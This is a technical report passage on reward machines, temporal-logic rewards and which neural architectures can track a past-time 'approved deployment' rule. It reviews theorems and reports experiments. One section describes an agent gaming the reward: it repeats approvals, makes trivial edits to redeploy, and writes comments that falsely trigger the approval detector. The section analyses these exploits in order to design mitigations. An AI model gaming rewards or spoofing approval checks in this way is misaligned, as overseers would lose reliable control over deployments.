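| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, though often only slightly. Handcrafted rewards were best in nine of the 12 environments. The quantitative monitor's benefit depends on having a useful measure of progress. In grid worlds, the straight-line distance to a goal ignores obstacles, so Adalat and Belardinelli often kept true-or-false propositions there. The pole-balancing comparison also favours their method, because the completion score averages the same two quantities that the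 quantitative monitor rewards.

### Learning about every automaton state from one experience

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the future reward for each action in each state. A version for reward machines, called QRM, keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. After every step, it calculates what reward and next machine state the same events would have produced from each machine state, and uses the results to update every set of estimates.

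Suppose each approval allows one reward, and the release system deploys code without approval. In the state "no approval available", the deployment earns 0. In the state "approval available", the same deployment would have earned 1 and used up the approval. The agent can therefore learn the value of an approved deployment before it has made one. This works because the machine state affects only the reward, not how the environment responds to an action.

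Camacho and colleagues compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning that received the machine state as an input. They ran each method 30 times in each of three environments and measured reward as a share of the maximum possible. QRM learned much faster in all three. Each environment had four to ten tasks, and QRM also used every experience to update the estimates for the other tasks.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent actually achieved. If a robot carries a box to the wrong place, the algorithm also learns from the episode as if that place had been the goal. This is impossible if the formula contains only a yes-or-no proposition such as "box delivered", which doesn't record the box's location, so the paper's formulas include the coordinates. In continuous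 control tasks with complex goals, the combination worked better than updating all machine states alone.

### Policies that take a formula as input

The methods described so far need retraining whenever the formula changes. Other researchers train one policy on many formulas and give it the current formula as an input, so that it can follow formulas it wasn't trained on.

LTL2Action (2021) rewrites the formula after each step to show what remains to be done, then passes the result to a neural network. DeepLTL (2025) builds the whole automaton and searches it for sequences of events to reach and avoid. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents SemLTL, which builds automaton states only as the agent reaches them and describes each state to the policy with numbers calculated from the formulas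 attached to it.

One of these numbers estimates how much an event would help satisfy the formula. The formula F r ∧ FG y means "reach r at some point, and eventually stay at y forever". The program treats its two parts as independent yes-or-no variables. Only one of the four combinations makes the formula true, so it scores 0.25. Once the agent has reached r, only FG y remains, which scores 0.5. The policy therefore receives the difference, +0.25, as the value of r. The estimate is crude, since F r ∧ G ¬r also scores 0.25 even though no trace can satisfy it.

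Other numbers indicate which events will matter later. In one test, the agent has to collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, each in a different room, and it cannot leave a room after entering. An agent that considers only the first subtask picks the correct room half the time. SemLTL learned to choose correctly, but it succeeded only half the time without the numbers about later events.

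The table gives success rates for tasks in which the agent must reach several places in order while avoiding another. LetterWorld is a grid, and ZoneEnv is a continuous navigation environment.

| Tasks | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 states | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, large | 1,072 states | 12% | no action within 600 seconds | 91% |
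| ZoneEnv, small | 9 states | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| ZoneEnv, large | 1,162 states | 39% | no action within 600 seconds | 79% |

On the large tasks, SemLTL built only about seven automaton states per run. DeepLTL remains competitive when the automaton is small enough to search.

Cloete and colleagues extend such policies to propositions with numerical parameters, such as "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)". They feed the parameters into the network's representation of the formula, so the policy can handle positions not seen in training. With a simulated four-legged robot, this raised success rates to between 94.9% and 99.7%, and three other ways of supplying the parameters generally did much worse. Both papers test future-time formulas that describe a task to carry out, so their results may not extend to a rule like the release condition, which repeatedly rewards the same kind of event.

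### When a correct formula produces the wrong behaviour

A formula can be true at exactly the intended steps on every test trace and still encourage bad behaviour, because a trained agent influences which traces occur. The repaired release formula gives one reward per approval. If the agent can obtain approvals at will, its best plan is to request a new review after every deployment and deploy the same code again. The trace a, d, a, d, … has a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74, while deploying once returns 0.9.

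The designer can penalize redundant approvals by adding the pair (a ∧ Yu : −1). In each further round, the agent then loses 1 for the approval and earns a reward worth only 0.9 at that moment, so it stops. A mask that blocks review requests while u is on has the same effect.

Another solution is the formula that rewards each version of the code only once. But if the agent can also change the code, it can repeatedly make a trivial edit, get it approved and deploy it. The resulting trace a, d, c, a, d, c, … has a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.729) = 3.32. No formula over a, c and d can prevent this without affecting useful edits, because a trivial edit and a useful one produce the same trace.

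The same limit applies to anything else that the propositions leave out. If the designer cares whether deployments work, the trace has to record failures. Let f mean "the software is failing", and let g again stand for d ∧ u. The formula

YYYg ∧ ¬f ∧ ¬Yf ∧ ¬YYf

rewards an approved deployment three steps later if no failure has occurred since. The delay reduces the reward's discounted value by a factor of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the designer has to give 1.37 to keep the incentive as strong as before.

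Errors in the labelling function can also persist in memory. Suppose the detector falsely reports an approval in 1% of steps. False approvals then make the formula d ∧ Ya, which looks back only one step, wrong in at most 1% of steps. With ¬c S a, however, one false report keeps u on until the next code change. If 50 steps pass after a change without a real approval, the probability that u is wrongly on is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A mask that uses the same bit would then allow unapproved deployments.

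Training can make such errors more frequent. In the release process above, the agent can expect more reward with u on than with u off, so it prefers whichever action is most likely to turn u on. If a comment with certain wording triggers the detector falsely 95% of the time, while a real review request succeeds 80% of the time, the agent will learn to write the comment.

Olivieri and colleagues argue that handwritten labelling functions are prone to errors and make formulas harder to interpret, because separate code defines what each proposition means. They write conditions such as "within distance r of the object, and the object weighs less than 10" directly in the formula, and a general-purpose solver evaluates them. This removes one source of mistakes, but the solver still depends on accurate measurements, and it cannot evaluate a proposition such as "a reviewer approved the code" if the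 only evidence is free text.

Requiring two independent signals for each approval, such as a log entry and a signed message, helps more in that case. If each signal is false in 1% of steps, both are false in only 0.01%, and the probability of a wrong bit after 50 steps falls from 39% to 0.5%. This calculation fails if one trick can fake both signals. Abate et al. and Cloete et al. leave unknown or uncertain labelling functions to future work, so the success rates of their policies apply only when the agent receives correct labels.

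## Which networks can represent a past-time pattern

In the methods described so far, a program computes the bit u = ¬c S a and passes it to the agent. Without that program, the agent's neural network receives only the events a, c and d, so it has to keep track of the bit itself.

A network can represent a pattern if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every trace. It learns the pattern if training arrives at such a setting. A proof that no such setting exists therefore rules out learning too, but training may never reach a setting that has been proved to exist. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained networks. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy, which often rest on weights that a researcher chose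 by hand.

Most of the theorems below concern a single network that has to handle traces of every length. Which patterns it can represent depends on details such as how it rounds numbers, which steps it can access, and what it does when it scores two steps as equally relevant.

### A recurrent unit that stores the approval bit

A recurrent network reads one event at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes the new state from the old state and the current event. The update algorithm for memory bits works the same way but stores true-or-false values.

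Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, analysed networks built from simple recurrent units. One of their two kinds of unit stores a number x and updates it by

new x = tanh(w·x + v)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The recurrent weight w is fixed, while v depends on the current event.

To store u, we can set w = 2 and let v be 4 for an approval, −4 for a code change and 0 for a deployment. If x starts at −0.96, its values on the release trace a, d, d, c, d, a, d are

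0.97, 0.96, 0.96, −0.97, −0.96, 0.97, 0.96

These are positive at exactly the steps where u is on. During a run of deployments, repeatedly applying tanh(2x) moves any positive x towards 0.96 and any negative x towards −0.96, so x keeps its sign and stays away from 0. With w below 1, x would shrink towards 0 during a long run, and rounding would eventually erase the bit. A second unit can record whether the current event is a deployment, and an output layer can check that both units are positive.

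### What chains of recurrent units can represent

A recurrent neural cascade arranges such units in a chain. Each unit receives the current event and the states of the units before it, and the only loops connect a unit to itself. Knorozova and Ronca proved that the regular languages recognised by cascades with positive recurrent weights are exactly the star-free ones. These cascades can therefore represent every pattern that PLTL can define.

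The unit in the example acts as an on/off switch. Chains of such switches can reproduce any counter-free automaton, a result that *Automata Cascades* (2022) traces to a theorem Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965.

Positive weights rule out parity. If w is positive, a larger x always leads to a larger new x. When the same event keeps repeating, x can therefore only keep moving in the direction of its first change or stay the same. It eventually levels off, whereas a parity bit has to keep alternating. With rounded numbers, each unit stops changing after finitely many repetitions, and the same argument then applies to the next unit in the chain.

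A negative weight removes this obstacle. The update tanh(−2x) flips the sign of x at every step, so the unit tracks whether the trace has even length. To cover all regular languages, Knorozova and Ronca propose adding units that implement groups, the algebraic counterpart of permutation automata.

Networks with loops between units can also represent every regular language. We can assign one unit to each pair of an automaton state and an event, and the unit switches on when the automaton reads that event in that state. Each unit depends only on the current event and which units were on one step earlier, so simple threshold units are enough. The automaton for the pattern "an even number of deployments so far" has two states and three events, so the network needs six units.

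*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) shows that a cascade with positive weights can recognise a pattern with an identity element only if a finite automaton can. An identity element is an event that can occur any number of times without affecting the result. The limit holds even with exact real numbers, which give each unit infinitely many possible values. For "as many approvals as deployments", a code change is an identity element. No finite automaton recognises this pattern, so no cascade with positive weights does either.

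One example is a reward for reaching a goal on a grid when the network receives only the agent's moves (left, right, up, down or stay). Staying is an identity element because it leaves the agent's position unchanged. The pattern is star-free on a finite grid, so a cascade can represent it, but on an infinite grid it would require unlimited counting.

Deployments are an identity element for ¬c S a, meaning that adding or removing them never changes whether the formula holds. This isn't true of the full release condition, because a trace containing only a earns no reward, but adding a deployment to it produces one. The 2023 theorem still covers the full condition because that condition is regular.

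The 2024 proof replaces each unit with a three-state automaton. For patterns with an identity element, a cascade of n units therefore can't represent any pattern that needs more than 3ⁿ states. "At least 1,000 deployments so far" needs 1,001 states, so a cascade needs at least seven units to represent it.

### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear update, which allows a computer to process the steps of a long trace in parallel during training. In a common version, each number h in the state changes separately:

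new h = λ·h + b

In some models λ is fixed, while in others both λ and b depend on the current input. The second kind can store u exactly. An approval sets λ = 0 and b = 1, a code change sets both to 0, and a deployment sets λ = 1 and b = 0, which leaves h unchanged.

With a fixed λ, the stored bit shrinks over time. Suppose λ = 0.4 and b is 1 for an approval, −1 for a change and 0 for a deployment. The latest approval or change outweighs all earlier ones together, because 0.4 + 0.4² + … is only about 0.67, so in exact arithmetic the sign of h shows which of the two happened last. But each deployment multiplies h by 0.4, so in 32-bit arithmetic h reaches zero after slightly more than 100 deployments in a row.

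If λ can depend on the input but always lies between 0 and 1, and the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, then state-space models of this kind can represent exactly the star-free languages. To see that they can evaluate any PLTL formula, we can give each temporal operator its own layer:

- For φ S ψ, set λ = 0 and b = 1 if ψ is true, λ = 1 and b = 0 if only φ is true, and both to 0 otherwise.
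- For Yφ, set λ = 1/3 and let b be the current value of φ. After subtracting b from the new h, the remainder is at least 1/3 if φ was true at the previous step and at most 1/6 if it was not.

Networks with no negative λ can do no more than this, because multiplying by such a λ, adding b and rounding never reverse the order of two numbers. When a sequence of events repeats, each number in the state therefore eventually has the same value at the end of every repetition, so the network cannot count in cycles. If λ = −1 is allowed, a deployment can reverse the sign of h, which lets the network track parity.

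### One attention lookup for "since"

A transformer assigns a list of numbers to every step and updates these lists layer by layer, rather than passing a state from one step to the next. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between steps, and a feedforward part, which processes each step separately.

In the attention part, step i gives a score sᵢⱼ to each step j that it can consult. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

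weight of step j = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Step i receives a weighted average of information from the steps its mask allows. A strict mask allows only earlier steps, while a non-strict mask also allows the current one.

This is soft attention. Theorists often study a simpler version called hard attention, which puts all the weight on the step with the highest score. Here, if several steps tie for the highest score, the latest of them gets all the weight.

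One layer of hard attention is enough for the release condition. Each step begins with three flags that show whether its event is a, c or d. The score of an earlier step is 1 for an approval or a change and 0 for a deployment, so attention selects the latest approval or change. It copies that step's approval flag, and the feedforward part computes

max(0, deployment flag + copied flag − 1)

The result is 1 if the current event is a deployment and the copied flag is 1, and 0 otherwise.

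| Step | Event | Latest earlier a or c | Copied flag | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | d | a at step 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 2 | d | a at step 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 3 | c | a at step 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | d | c at step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | a | c at step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | d | a at step 5 | 1 | **1** |

If there has been no approval or change, attention selects an earlier deployment, whose approval flag is 0. At step 0 there is no earlier step to attend to, and the result is also 0.

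*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) uses the same idea for every "since" formula. To evaluate φ S ψ, attention finds the latest earlier step at which φ is false or ψ is true, and copies the value of ψ from that step. The feedforward part then computes ψ ∨ (φ ∧ copied value), using the values of φ and ψ at the current step. For Yφ, all earlier steps get the same score, so the tie-breaking rule selects the previous step. Nested formulas need more layers.

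The translation also works in reverse. If attention selects the latest earlier step with property s and copies property v, its result is the value of

Y(¬s S (s ∧ v))

The researchers proved that transformers with hard attention, strict masking and no position information recognise exactly the star-free languages, which include the release condition but not parity. The proof works because, without position information, the numbers in such a network take only finitely many values, so a formula can describe each one.

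The number of layers a network needs depends on the pattern. For example, k layers can recognise that a trace contains k approvals with no deployment between them, but k − 1 layers cannot. So no fixed number of layers is enough for every PLTL formula.

### Masking and position in hard attention

In practice, most transformers use non-strict masks. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that hard attention with such a mask recognises only stutter-invariant star-free languages, meaning that immediately repeating an event never changes the result. The original release condition is stutter-invariant, but the repaired rule of one reward per approval is not, because it rewards the last step of a, d but not the last step of a, d, d.

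Position information can remove this limitation. If each step carries a flag showing whether its position is odd or even, the network can identify the previous step as the latest one with the opposite flag.

A transformer usually receives such information as a position embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the step's position. The original transformer computed these numbers with sines and cosines. If the frequencies are rational, the embedding repeats after a fixed number of steps, and transformers with hard attention and strict masking recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. AC⁰ is the class of problems that Boolean circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve.

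PLTL cannot define the set of traces that consist of an even number of deployments and nothing else, but this set is in AC⁰. A network can recognize it by checking that every event is a deployment and that the last position is even. If other events can occur in between, "an even number of deployments so far" is not in AC⁰, because the position no longer equals the number of deployments. The frequencies in the original transformer were not rational, so the theorem does not cover it exactly.

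### Why soft attention can lose track of the latest approval

Soft attention averages over steps with equal scores. If approvals and changes all get the same score and deployments get almost no weight, the average approval flag is the share of approvals among those events. That share does not show which came last. It is 1/3 on the trace c, c, a, d and 1 on a, d, both of which should earn a reward. It is 2/3 on a, a, c, d, which should not, so no threshold separates the cases.

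Adding layers does not solve the problem if the network has fixed precision, meaning it stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell proved in 2025 that transformers with soft attention, strict masking, fixed precision and no position information recognise exactly the languages of LTL[P]. The release condition and parity are both outside this class.

The proof concerns two sums in soft attention, the softmax denominator and the weighted average. The denominator adds up non-negative numbers, so with fixed precision its value depends only on how many earlier steps have each possible score, counted up to some limit. The weighted average has a limited number of non-zero terms, because the weights add up to 1 and each non-zero weight is at least the smallest positive number the format can store. In the standard 16-bit format this number is 2⁻²⁴, so at most about 16.8 million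 weights can be non-zero. Attention can therefore detect only how many earlier steps have a given property, up to a fixed limit. LTL[P] can express such limited counts by nesting P.

The same rounding also makes the other half of the proof difficult. If a network evaluates Pa by averaging over all earlier approvals, too many approvals make every weight round to zero, and the result is the same as if there were none. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The table shows how it works on the trace a, d, a, d, a when attention can cover only one step without the weights rounding to zero.

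| | Step 0 (a) | Step 1 (d) | Step 2 (a) | Step 3 (d) | Step 4 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer finds an earlier approval | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked: approval now, and first layer found another | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier marked step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pa: either layer found something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails from step 3 on because there are two earlier approvals. But the number of marked steps stays within the limit, so the second layer works on traces of any length.

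The crucial difference from hard attention is the tie-breaking rule. Li and Cotterell show that average-hard attention, which gives equal weight to all steps with the highest score, can recognise the same languages as soft attention. *Probability Distributions Computed by Hard-Attention Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that attention that selects a single step also corresponds to LTL[P] if ties go to the earliest step. The successful lookup in the previous table therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule that already provides the order of events.

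A non-strict mask weakens soft attention further. If a trace begins with two approvals, a network with a non-strict mask and no position information computes the same numbers for both steps, because the average of identical values is the same however many there are. The network therefore cannot recognise the set of traces whose first two events are approvals, although LTL[P] can define it.

Some architectures cannot track the order of events. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) examines transformers in which one part processes the whole input and another produces the output. When these transformers use soft attention and floating-point numbers to accept or reject traces, they recognise exactly the star-free languages that depend only on how often each event occurs, counted up to a limit. They therefore cannot distinguish the trace a, c, d from c, a, d.

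### What local attention adds

With local attention, each step can attend only to the k steps before it. Li and Cotterell proved in 2026 that transformers with fixed precision, no position information and only local attention correspond to a logic whose single operator means "at one of the previous k steps". If each layer combines local attention with attention to all earlier steps, the logic also includes P.

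A window of one step is the most expressive, because its operator is Y, which can be repeated to reach any fixed distance. With a window of two steps, attention can detect that one of the previous two events was an approval, but without position information it cannot tell which. Replacing one layer that has a k-step window can take up to k layers with one-step windows, so the one-step window may lose its advantage in a network with few layers.

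Local and global attention together still cannot represent the release condition, because LTL[P, Y] cannot define it. But local attention alone can represent the repaired rule if exactly one of the events a, c and d occurs at each step. In that case, (¬c ∧ ¬d) S a is true only when the latest event is an approval, so the repaired rule is equivalent to d ∧ Ya. The repaired rule is therefore easier for this architecture to represent, although it looks more complicated. If a fourth event, such as a test run, can occur between the approval and the deployment, this equivalence no longer holds, and the repaired rule is also outside LTL[P, Y].

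### Bounded length, position, precision and written steps

The negative results for soft attention apply when a single network must work on traces of every length. If approvals and changes alternate at most k times, a formula with enough nested P operators can define the release condition, so a soft-attention network can represent it. The required nesting depth grows with k. A network can also track parity up to a fixed number of deployments.

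Position information allows a much smaller solution. Each earlier approval or change gets a score of minus its distance in steps, and deployments get a score of minus infinity. Each step further back reduces the weight by a factor of about 2.7, so the latest approval or change always gets at least 63% of the total. The weighted average of the approval flags is then at least 0.63 if the latest such event was an approval and at most 0.37 if it was a change. In exact arithmetic, one layer of soft attention can therefore handle traces of any length.

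With fixed precision, this construction has a length limit. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent every whole number above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). Beyond that distance, neighbouring steps can get the same score, so attention may average an approval with a change. The limit disappears if precision grows with the logarithm of the length. For example, 34 bits can give ten billion distances distinct values.

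More precision also lets transformers represent other patterns. Altabaa and colleagues describe C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many steps so far have a given property and compare the counts. A compiler can translate these programs into soft-attention transformers. C-RASP can express "as many approvals as deployments", which no hard-attention transformer of the kind above can represent. But C-RASP models attention only as an average over all steps so far, so it has no direct way to look up the latest approval. Altabaa and colleagues note that C-RASP and the star-free languages each contain patterns the other lacks.

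Even if precision increases with input length, transformers with soft attention can only compute functions in TC⁰, which extends AC⁰ with gates that test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. TC⁰ includes both the release condition and parity, so this limit rules out neither. Researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that compute parity, but Li and Cotterell point out that these need specially designed position encodings, which fixed precision cannot always represent.

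One of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested is based only on how much information must pass from the earlier part of a trace to the later part. Under this theory, every regular language is easy, including parity, which needs only one bit.

A transformer can also write the bit down, for example as "on" or "off" after each event. The next value of u then depends only on the current event and the last word written, both at fixed distances. Parity works the same way with "even" and "odd". The network still needs a way to find the previous word, such as hard attention, local attention or position information, but it no longer has to search the whole trace. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can simulate any computation. Yang, Chiang and Angluin cite a more exact result, that transformers with average-hard attention can solve exactly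 the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if the number of steps they write is polynomial in the length of the input.

### Predicting the next event

The theorems above concern classifiers, which read a whole trace and output yes or no. A language model instead predicts the next event at each step. Yang, Svete and colleagues compare the two uses. In the simplest version of prediction, the network lists which events may come next and whether the trace may end. A trace belongs to the language if the network allowed every event in it and allowed it to end where it does.

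This change makes some patterns easier for fixed-precision soft attention. One example is (ad)*, in which approvals and deployments alternate. A classifier has to check that the whole trace alternates, which LTL[P] cannot do. A predictor only has to allow a deployment after each approval, and either an approval or the end of the trace at the start and after each deployment. If a trace breaks the rule, the predictor has already rejected it at that step.

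The same applies to the rule H(d → u), "every deployment so far was approved". A predictor can allow a deployment whenever the latest event is an approval or a deployment. If the latest event is a deployment, the predictor allowed it, so the approval is still valid. A classifier cannot use this shortcut, because it also has to reject traces that contain unapproved deployments. The shortcut also fails for a network that must assign the release reward on such traces, because the approval bit is off after c, d but on after a, d.

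Even with prediction, neither kind of network can represent (aad)*, where each deployment follows exactly two approvals, because it would have to distinguish the first approval of each pair from the second.

Hard attention with ties going to the latest step gains nothing from this kind of prediction. Turning a predictor into a classifier requires a formula that checks whether every event was allowed given the events before it. Such a formula needs H and Y, which PLTL already has. The opposite conversion is always possible but can take a lot of computation, because a predictor has to determine whether some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the formula. Unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers doubt, no polynomial-time method can construct a formula for this in every case.

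Networks that can count can need fewer layers for prediction than for classification. Yang, Svete and colleagues discuss traces of alternating blocks of two events, such as some approvals, then some deployments, then more approvals. With k layers, soft-attention classifiers can handle k blocks, while predictors can handle k + 2. These networks have fixed precision outside attention but unlimited precision within it.

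Real language models assign probabilities to events. The probability of a trace is a product with one factor per step, so a single model can assign infinitely many different values across traces. A classifier based on PLTL formulas can assign only finitely many, because its formulas have only finitely many combinations of truth values.

### Comparison of architectures

The table applies to networks that classify whole traces. "Parity" means an even number of deployments so far, with other events allowed in between.

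| Network | Assumptions | Patterns it can represent | Release condition | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | threshold units with loops between them | all regular languages | yes | yes |
| Recurrent cascade | tanh units, positive recurrent weights | among regular languages, the star-free ones | yes | no |
| State-space model | separate updates, λ depends on the input and lies between 0 and 1, fixed precision | star-free languages | yes | no |
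| Hard-attention transformer | strict mask, ties go to the latest step, no position information | star-free languages | yes | no |
| Hard-attention transformer | as above, but non-strict mask | stutter-invariant star-free languages | yes | no |
| Hard-attention transformer | strict mask, sine and cosine embeddings with rational frequencies | regular languages in AC⁰ | yes | no |
| Soft-attention transformer | strict mask, fixed precision, no position information | LTL[P] | no | no |
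| Soft-attention transformer | as above, but only local attention with a window of one step | patterns that depend on a fixed number of latest events | no | no |
| Soft-attention transformer | as above, with both local and global attention | LTL[P, Y] | no | no |
| Soft-attention encoder–decoder | floating-point numbers, accepts or rejects traces | star-free languages that ignore order | no | no |
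| Soft-attention transformer | suitable position information, precision increases with length | some or all of TC⁰ | yes | yes |
| Transformer with written steps | average-hard attention, polynomially many steps | all problems solvable in polynomial time | yes | yes |

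## Whether supervised training finds the representation

Supervised training is the easiest way for a network to learn a pattern it can represent. The network receives many traces, each labelled with the correct answer, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The network doesn't have to explore, and the feedback on each trace is immediate.

### Training on short traces and testing on long ones

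A network can learn a shortcut, which in this report means a rule that labels every training trace correctly but fails on others. Suppose approvals and code changes never alternate more than four times in the training traces. A network can then count the alternations up to four and use the count to work out which event came last, but it will fail on a trace with five.

The standard test is to train on short traces and test on longer ones. The update rule for u is the same at step 400 as at step 4, so a network that has learned it should do equally well at both. If accuracy falls on longer traces, the network has probably learned a shortcut, but the cause may also be that it never trained on the position embeddings for later steps. To rule out the second cause, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, start each training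 trace at a random position within a longer range.

Early results were hard to explain. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that learn when to keep or overwrite their memory. The LSTMs did well across the whole benchmark, while the transformers failed on longer traces from some very simple languages. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) supplied a test procedure and code that later studies adapted.

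*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reported more hopeful results. It uses "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean a computation that replaces many sequential automaton steps with a few parallel layers. Using attention to look up the latest approval is one example, and it can be exact. The paper proved that such shortcuts exist for many automata and showed that ordinary training finds them. Later work showed that the learned solutions often fail on longer or unusual traces.

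### How closely success follows the logic

In 2025, Li and Cotterell trained the kind of transformer their theorem describes, with soft attention, a strict mask and no position information. It had five layers and trained for a million steps on traces of up to 40 events. They tested it on lengths from 41 to 500, with 512 traces per length. They did 15 runs for each of 12 languages and counted a language as learned if at least one run made no errors. The table shows accuracies for eight of the languages.

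| Pattern | In LTL[P]? | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first event is a | yes | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| an a, and at some later step a d | yes | 100% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| an a at some step | yes | 100% | 88.8% | 93.0% |
| the last event is a | no | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |
| an a directly followed by a d at some point | no | 62.1% | 57.9% | 100% |
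| (ad)* | no | 87.7% | 71.5% | 88.8% |
| an even number of a's | no | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% |
| some a's, then equally many d's | no | 83.3% | 53.6% | 86.9% |

The transformer learned all five languages in LTL[P] and none of the other seven. The best LSTM run was perfect on all 12, so the training data contained enough information. The transformer's failure on "the last event is a" is less odd than it looks because these networks produce their output one step after the end of the trace, not at the last event.

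Two mirror-image patterns show the difference most clearly. In one, no x comes before the first a and no y comes after it. In the other, the same holds for the last a. The transformer learned the first pattern perfectly but reached at most 90% on the second. A rule about the latest approval is difficult in the same way.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to predict the next event in these two patterns. They then used a probe, a small classifier that predicts the automaton's state from a network's internal activations. The probe separated the states for the "first a" pattern but not for the "last a" pattern, even though 98.3% of the best network's individual predictions for "last a" were correct.

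The expressivity theorem does not by itself imply these failures, because it concerns traces of unlimited length, and at 500 events no attention weight had to round to zero. The experiments therefore also show that training did not find solutions that worked even over this limited range. The results also agreed with the masking theorem. On "the first two events are both approvals", the best network with a strict mask scored 100%, while the best with a non-strict mask scored 95.8%.

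In 2026, Li and Cotterell repeated the test with local attention, global attention and a mixture of the two. One of their eight languages contains the release switch. Using this report's letters and an extra event e, its traces consist of any sequence of a's, c's and d's, then an a, then only d's and e's. Among traces without e, these are exactly the ones where ¬c S a holds at the end. The table gives the best results without position information. The last column shows the length up to which a network made no errors.

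| Attention | Best accuracy | Longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|
| local, window of 1 step | 78.4% | none |
| local, window of 4 steps | 99.2% | none |
| global | 91.2% | 100 |
| global and local, window of 1 step | 100.0% | 114 |
| global and local, window of 2 steps | 100.0% | 455 |
| global and local, window of 4 steps | 96.3% | 84 |

No network was perfect up to length 500, and the two entries of 100.0% are rounded up. This agrees with the theorem that LTL[P, Y] cannot express the release condition.

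The second row shows that a network can have high average accuracy without being able to track the pattern. With five layers and a window of four steps, this network can use only the last 20 steps, so it cannot determine whether an approval from 30 steps ago still stands. It scores 99.2% because the last 20 events are enough to determine the answer in most test traces. The same limit casts doubt on the one apparent exception to the theory. With rotary position embeddings, the local network with a four-step window was perfect up to length 500 on a language of nested brackets, which no network limited to the last 20 steps can fully recognise. The test traces probably contained no cases that would have exposed this limit.

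Results were much better for the repaired release rule, tested as d ∧ Ya, the form it takes when a, c and d are the only events. Networks with a one-step local window learned it perfectly up to length 500 in every run, with or without global attention. Networks with only global attention reached at most 54.9%, and neither of the two position embeddings tested made up for the lack of local attention.

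### The flip-flop experiments

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied the switch on its own. Its traces are series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, the bit after "ignore" doesn't matter, and after "read" the network must output the bit written last. Writing 1 corresponds to an approval, writing 0 to a code change, and "ignore" to a deployment or any other event that doesn't change u.

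All training and test traces had 256 instructions, so these experiments vary the spacing of events but not the length of the traces. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". The sparse test traces had 98% "ignore" and the dense ones 10%, with the rest split equally between "write" and "read".

Long gaps are rare in the training data. The probability that 100 instructions in a row contain no "write" is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse traces it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

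A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the transformers' training data and steps. The main transformer, which had six layers and 19 million parameters, appeared perfect on new traces like those it was trained on but made occasional errors on both sparse and dense ones. Its error rate varied between runs and over the course of a single run. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different settings and found none that reliably removed the errors without changing the training data.

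The failures occur partly because soft attention spreads out over longer sequences. Suppose the latest "write" scores 5 points higher than every other step. Its share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), where n is the number of other steps, so it gets 88% for n = 20 but only 43% for n = 200. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) attributes the failures to this dilution.

Dilution can't explain all of the errors. Liu and colleagues tried penalties that push attention to concentrate on a few steps. These cut errors about tenfold, but some of the networks still concentrated their attention on the wrong "write". One focused on the first "write" in the trace instead of the latest. Liu and colleagues also proved, for a simple one-layer model, that even hard attention selects the wrong step unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

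More varied training data reduced errors the most. When a third of the traces had 90% "ignore", a third 98% and a third 10%, errors fell sharply on all three kinds, and 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Larger networks, longer training and more data of the original kind helped far less, and some changes reduced errors on sparse traces but increased them on dense ones.

### Counting programs as a predictor

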